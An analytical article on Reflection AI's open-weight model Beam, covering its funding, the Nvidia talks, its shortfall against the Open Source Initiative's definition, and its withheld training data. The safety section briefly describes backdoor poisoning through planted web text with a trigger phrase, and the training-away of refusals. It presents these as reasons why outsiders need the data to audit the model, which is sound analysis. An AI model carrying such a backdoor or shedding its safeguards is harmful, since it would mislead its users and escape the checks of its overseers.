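Selling tokens is unlikely to close the gap. Reflection would have to sell 125 trillion tokens a month at Together's output price to cover the SpaceX payments, even if serving them cost nothing. That is about five times as many tokens as it used to pretrain Beam. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million, with a range from $5 million to $380 million. A year of revenue at the median would pay for about 12 days of SpaceX's chips, and a year at the top of the range would pay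 for about two and a half months.

These forecasts are rough, and one large government contract could make them badly wrong. But based on these figures, Reflection will probably depend mainly on investors for the next few years.

### The talks with Nvidia

Nvidia may be the most important of these investors and has already invested $800 million in Reflection. On 10 October, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy the company or invest more. Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) adds that the two sides were also considering an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company.

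An acqui-hire could avoid a long regulatory review, although that has become less certain. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured an earlier deal with the chip start-up Groq to escape such a review, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's source described narrower talks about more investment or computing power, and said the companies had not agreed on terms.

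Turing Post later wrote that the October reports "were not a completed deal", and neither company appears to have announced one by early December.

Nvidia has a reason to support Reflection even if Beam never makes money. Every organisation that runs its own copy of Beam needs chips, and Nvidia sells most of them. Laskin makes a similar argument about China, calling open models Trojan horses for the infrastructure that comes with them. Kosner gives the example of a DeepSeek model designed partly for Huawei's chips. If this is right, Nvidia could benefit more from a free American model than the company that trained it.

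### Who needs an American open model?

Many American companies already use open models, often Chinese ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report on this trend that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November 2026. The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples, and found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

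The chairs consider this a security risk. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. If Congress or the administration did this, some of Reflection's potential customers would have to switch models, and Beam's price would deter few of them. But companies without federal contracts could keep using Chinese models, and those that did switch could also choose models from Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia or Thinking Machines.

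Governments may be more willing than start-ups to pay for control. Turing Post cites a McKinsey estimate that sovereignty requirements could influence $500–600 billion of annual AI spending by 2030, but expects most of the money to go first to infrastructure, cloud services and deployment. This could explain why Reflection wants to build AI factories as well as models.

Turing Post doubts that government demand can sustain the company. Government contracts can be large, but they are slow and uneven, and a company that relied on them might end up as "a research arm of the US state". Antonoglou answered, in his interview with the newsletter, that businesses want full control over their AI as much as governments do, and that Chinese labs have shown that open models can succeed commercially. Turing Post replied that those labs have advantages Reflection lacks, including large domestic platforms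 and stronger state support.

When the interviewer pointed out that even supporters of open models rarely use them in their daily work, Antonoglou attributed this to the models' quality: "People just want to use the best models out there." He expected this to change once an open model came close to the frontier. Beam has since come out and ranks tenth among open-weight models, which is probably not as close as he meant. For now, Reflection's best customers are likely to be organisations that can't use a Chinese model and don't want a closed one.

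## Is this open enough?

Few people have publicly criticised Reflection for withholding its training data. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, came close in October 2025, a year before Beam. He welcomed Reflection's $2 billion funding round but told TechCrunch that the challenge would be to share both models and datasets quickly. Reflection has since shared one model but not its training data.

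The newsletter Turing Post was more critical. In March 2026, it objected to the phrase "open science" and placed Reflection's policy closer to those of Meta and Mistral than to Ai2's. After Beam came out, it dropped its complaint that Reflection had nothing to show for its money, but still noted that open weights "do not mean a fully open training process".

Ai2, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative don't appear to have commented on what Beam's release left out. Most of the relevant criticism is about other companies. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant complained that Mistral could release weights under Apache 2.0 and benefit from "open-washing" (looking more open than it is). The participant argued that releasing weights without the data and code behind them was "not a very meaningful form of openness".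 The complaint also applies to Beam, which has the same licence and the same gaps, although Reflection has documented its data much better than many companies.

### Beam and the Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI (version 1.0) requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

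| Requirement | What Reflection has published | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on approved terms | Beam's finished weights, under Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Code for running the model | Configurations and low-level code for common software | Mostly |
| Code for training the model and filtering the data | Fine-tuning recipes, but not the training pipeline or the page parser | No |
| Complete description of the data, including where it came from | A detailed account of the filtering and a vague one of the sources | Partly |
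| List of all public data used and where to get it | Common Crawl, without the subset used, and seven open collections of coding tasks | No |
| List of all data available from third parties and where to get it | "Third-party providers" and vendors, without names | No |

Beam meets the definition's requirement for weights but not those for training code and data information. Deutscher reports that Reflection plans to contribute some of what it learned to open-source AI tools, which may narrow the gap on code. Although Beam's weights have an open-source licence, Reflection couldn't call just the weights open source either, because the definition applies the same test to them.

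The Open Source Initiative doesn't review individual systems, so an official verdict on Beam is unlikely. But volunteers tested its definition on existing models, and *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists OLMo and Pythia as passing and Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral as failing. Mixtral is the closest to Beam, since its weights were also released under Apache 2.0. It presumably failed because of what Mistral didn't release.

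Reflection could meet this definition and still keep a lot of its data private. A developer has to share data that anyone may freely redistribute, and explain where others can find or buy data that is available elsewhere. For data that it can't share "for explainable reasons", such as personal information, a detailed description is enough. Reflection would have to publish its code, name its suppliers and list its sources. Listing the sources might not take much work, since the pretraining text is already tagged by source.

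When the definition came out, BigDATAwire (2024) reported that it doesn't require developers to make their training data available. Some people think this makes it too weak. One participant in the discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* doubted that anyone could build an equivalent system from a description of the data, and suggested that some organisation should try.

The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to the very few models trained only on open data. It would exclude most medical AI, for example, because hospitals can't publish patient records. The initiative also reports that its volunteers considered the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a system than the data.

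This is a good answer for people who want to modify a model, but it is less convincing for people who want to study one, because a description of a dataset can be wrong and only someone with the dataset can find the mistake. Beam doesn't meet even the weaker standard, so it doesn't qualify as open under either one.

### Models that come with their data

The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates how open AI models are, has no entry for Beam because the model was released after the index's latest update, on 27 August 2026. The index covers training data, weights, code, documentation and licences, and it treats the base model separately from the finished one. Reflection would lose marks for not releasing Beam Base.

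A similar release suggests how Beam might rank in the European Open Source AI Index. Reka AI released the weights of Reka Flash 3.1 under Apache 2.0 in 2025. The index's entry, *Reka Flash*, reports finding no data sources, training code, base model or hardware description, and the model ranks near the bottom. Beam would probably rank higher, because Reflection has described its hardware at length and its data in part, but it would share the most serious gaps.

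OLMo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 with its data and code, is fourth in the index. K2-V2, from the research group LLM360, is thirteenth. The OLMo 3 model in the index has 32 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as Beam, but that doesn't by itself show that full openness only works for smaller research models.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 suggests that a company can publish training data and still compete with Beam. Turing Post describes Nemotron 3 as a family of open models, data and software libraries. On World-Class Biology, a test of advanced problem-solving in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the family's Ultra model scored 37.5% and Beam scored 37.9%. One biology test doesn't show that the two models are equally good overall.

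Nvidia can benefit from giving its data away, though, because companies that use it to train models will probably buy Nvidia's chips. Ai2 is a non-profit, but Reflection has to persuade investors that it owns something valuable, so it has more to lose by publishing its data.

### Laskin's defence

Laskin defended the policy to TechCrunch in October 2025. He argued that the weights matter most because anyone can use and tinker with them, while only a handful of companies could use the training infrastructure.

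He is right about the infrastructure. Reflection's main reinforcement learning run used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours. A university group with one eight-GPU server would need about a century to repeat it. The run would cost around $65 million at Together's hourly price for a B200 chip, although a large customer would pay less. Pretraining took up to another 4 million GPU-hours.

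Much of the software also solves problems that small groups don't have. Reflection recorded 99 failures during the reinforcement learning run, and its systems fixed 89 of them automatically. They also saved the run's full state, 14.5 terabytes, every two training steps. A student with one server could learn something from reading this code but would have little reason to run it.

The argument doesn't work for the data, because people can learn a lot from training data without training a large model. Reflection itself tested every change to its pretraining recipe on a series of smaller models, starting at about 300 million active weights (the ones a model uses for any one token). It found that models with fewer than about half a billion were too small to learn much from.

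A test at half a billion is fairly cheap. The computing power needed for pretraining grows roughly with the number of active weights multiplied by the number of tokens. Beam has 23.4 billion active weights. If the small model gets as many tokens per weight as Beam did, both numbers shrink by a factor of about 47, so the saving is

$$\left(\frac{23.4}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}200.$$

That brings 4 million GPU-hours down to about 1,900, or ten days on an eight-GPU server. At Together's price, the run would cost less than $20,000. A researcher with Reflection's data could use runs like this to find out whether the PDFs improved the model's maths, or what happens when the synthetic text is left out.

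Other uses of the data, such as searching it for benchmark questions or a particular book, don't require training a model. The 13.7 trillion unique tokens would take up about 55 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a few large hard drives.

Reflection has benefited from this kind of research by others. It tested the public DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers before training its own, and it scored sample documents much as FineWeb-Edu's creators had. Its method of repeating the best web text came from OLMo 3. In Reflection's tests, the repetition schedule it chose was about 10% more compute-efficient than using all the retained text equally.

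Reflection has given something back by describing its methods in detail, but it has not released its quality classifier. Researchers could run this small model without a huge cluster, so it would be useful to many people who could never train Beam. By Laskin's own standard, Reflection should have released it.

### The industry's case for open weights

Reflection has also joined a broader campaign for open-weight models. It was one of the first 25 signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter Nvidia published in July 2026. By August, more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI and Google, had signed alongside Nvidia. Reflection was still on the list, which did not include Ai2 or the Open Source Initiative.

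The signatories argue on economic grounds that start-ups and universities can build on a strong model without paying to train one, and can use a small, cheap model for routine jobs and save the most powerful ones for hard problems. The signatories also argue that competition keeps prices down and that customers get the control Laskin also promises.

The signatories also argue that open weights help with security. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to anticipate attacks. Closed models can also be stolen or misused, and they can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice. The signatories admit that release is irreversible and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they don't think this justifies a ban.

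These are good reasons to prefer open weights to a closed model, but they don't justify withholding the training data, and the signatories give no reasons for doing so. They do ask policymakers to invest in "shared training assets", including datasets. A company can consistently ask for public datasets while keeping its own private. But the request only makes sense if datasets are useful to people who can't afford to build their own, and those people could use Reflection's data too.

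Signing the letter doesn't imply opposition to open data either. Hugging Face signed it, and so did EleutherAI, the research group whose Pythia was one of the models that passed the Open Source Initiative's trial.

### Can outsiders check Beam's safety?

Reflection also claims in its mission statement that open systems are safer, because more researchers can find vulnerabilities and improve safeguards when systems are "open to inspection" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Antonoglou has made the same argument in interviews, according to Turing Post. In the technical report, Reflection makes the narrower claim that researchers can inspect and stress-test a model when its *weights* are open.

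The narrower claim is true. Outsiders can try to trick Beam into helping with an attack as often as they like, without an account that the company could close. They can train away its refusals and measure what it knows. They can also study its internal workings, which is impossible through an ordinary chat service, and repeat each other's tests on exactly the same model years later.

For example, anyone with access to the questions can check Reflection's results on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with viruses that could be used as weapons. Beam scored 61%, the highest of the thirteen open models that Reflection tested, though the next four were within about a point. SecureBio, which supplied the comparison with humans, reports that a score of 31% beats the median expert.

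The weights don't show where this knowledge came from or whether Reflection tried to remove it. In the introduction to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company writes that it filtered "harmful content" from the pretraining data, but the safety chapter describes narrower filtering. Reflection removed sexual and other "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal information, and it plans to add "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". This suggests that it didn't look specifically for text such as instructions for growing dangerous viruses.

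Researchers with the data could find out how much of this text remained. They could then train two small models, one with the text and one without, and see whether removing it reduced dangerous knowledge without damaging knowledge of ordinary biology. This would help make the next model safe more than another test of Beam's refusals, which are easy to train away.

The data would also help testers detect deliberate sabotage. Someone could plant text on the web that teaches a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Testers who have only the weights might never guess the phrase, but with the data they could at least search for suspicious repeated text. For now, outsiders can't judge how careful Reflection's unnamed web suppliers were.

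There is a reasonable safety argument against publishing all the training data. A full release would include any personal information that the filters missed, and it might give people with bad intentions a convenient collection of dangerous documents. But Reflection could give vetted researchers access, or run a service for checking whether a particular document is in the data. Either would make its safety claim much stronger without a full release.

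### Why keep the data private?

Reflection doesn't appear to have given a reason for withholding its training data. Laskin argues that the weights are the most useful thing to release, but this doesn't explain why the company shouldn't release other things too.

Copyright may be one reason Reflection withholds its training data. The Open Source Initiative points out that laws that allow a company to train on a text often don't allow it to share the text, and Reflection used licensed textbooks as well as web pages. Its contracts may also prevent it from sharing data it bought. A vendor that sells practice tasks to several AI companies wouldn't want one of them to give the tasks away.

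These reasons could explain why Reflection withholds the documents and the vendors' tasks, and confidentiality clauses might explain why it doesn't name its suppliers. They don't explain why it withholds its page parser, quality classifiers and prompts for its AI judges, which it made itself. The most likely reason for withholding those is competition, which is an ordinary reason for a company to keep a secret but has nothing to do with whether outsiders could use them.
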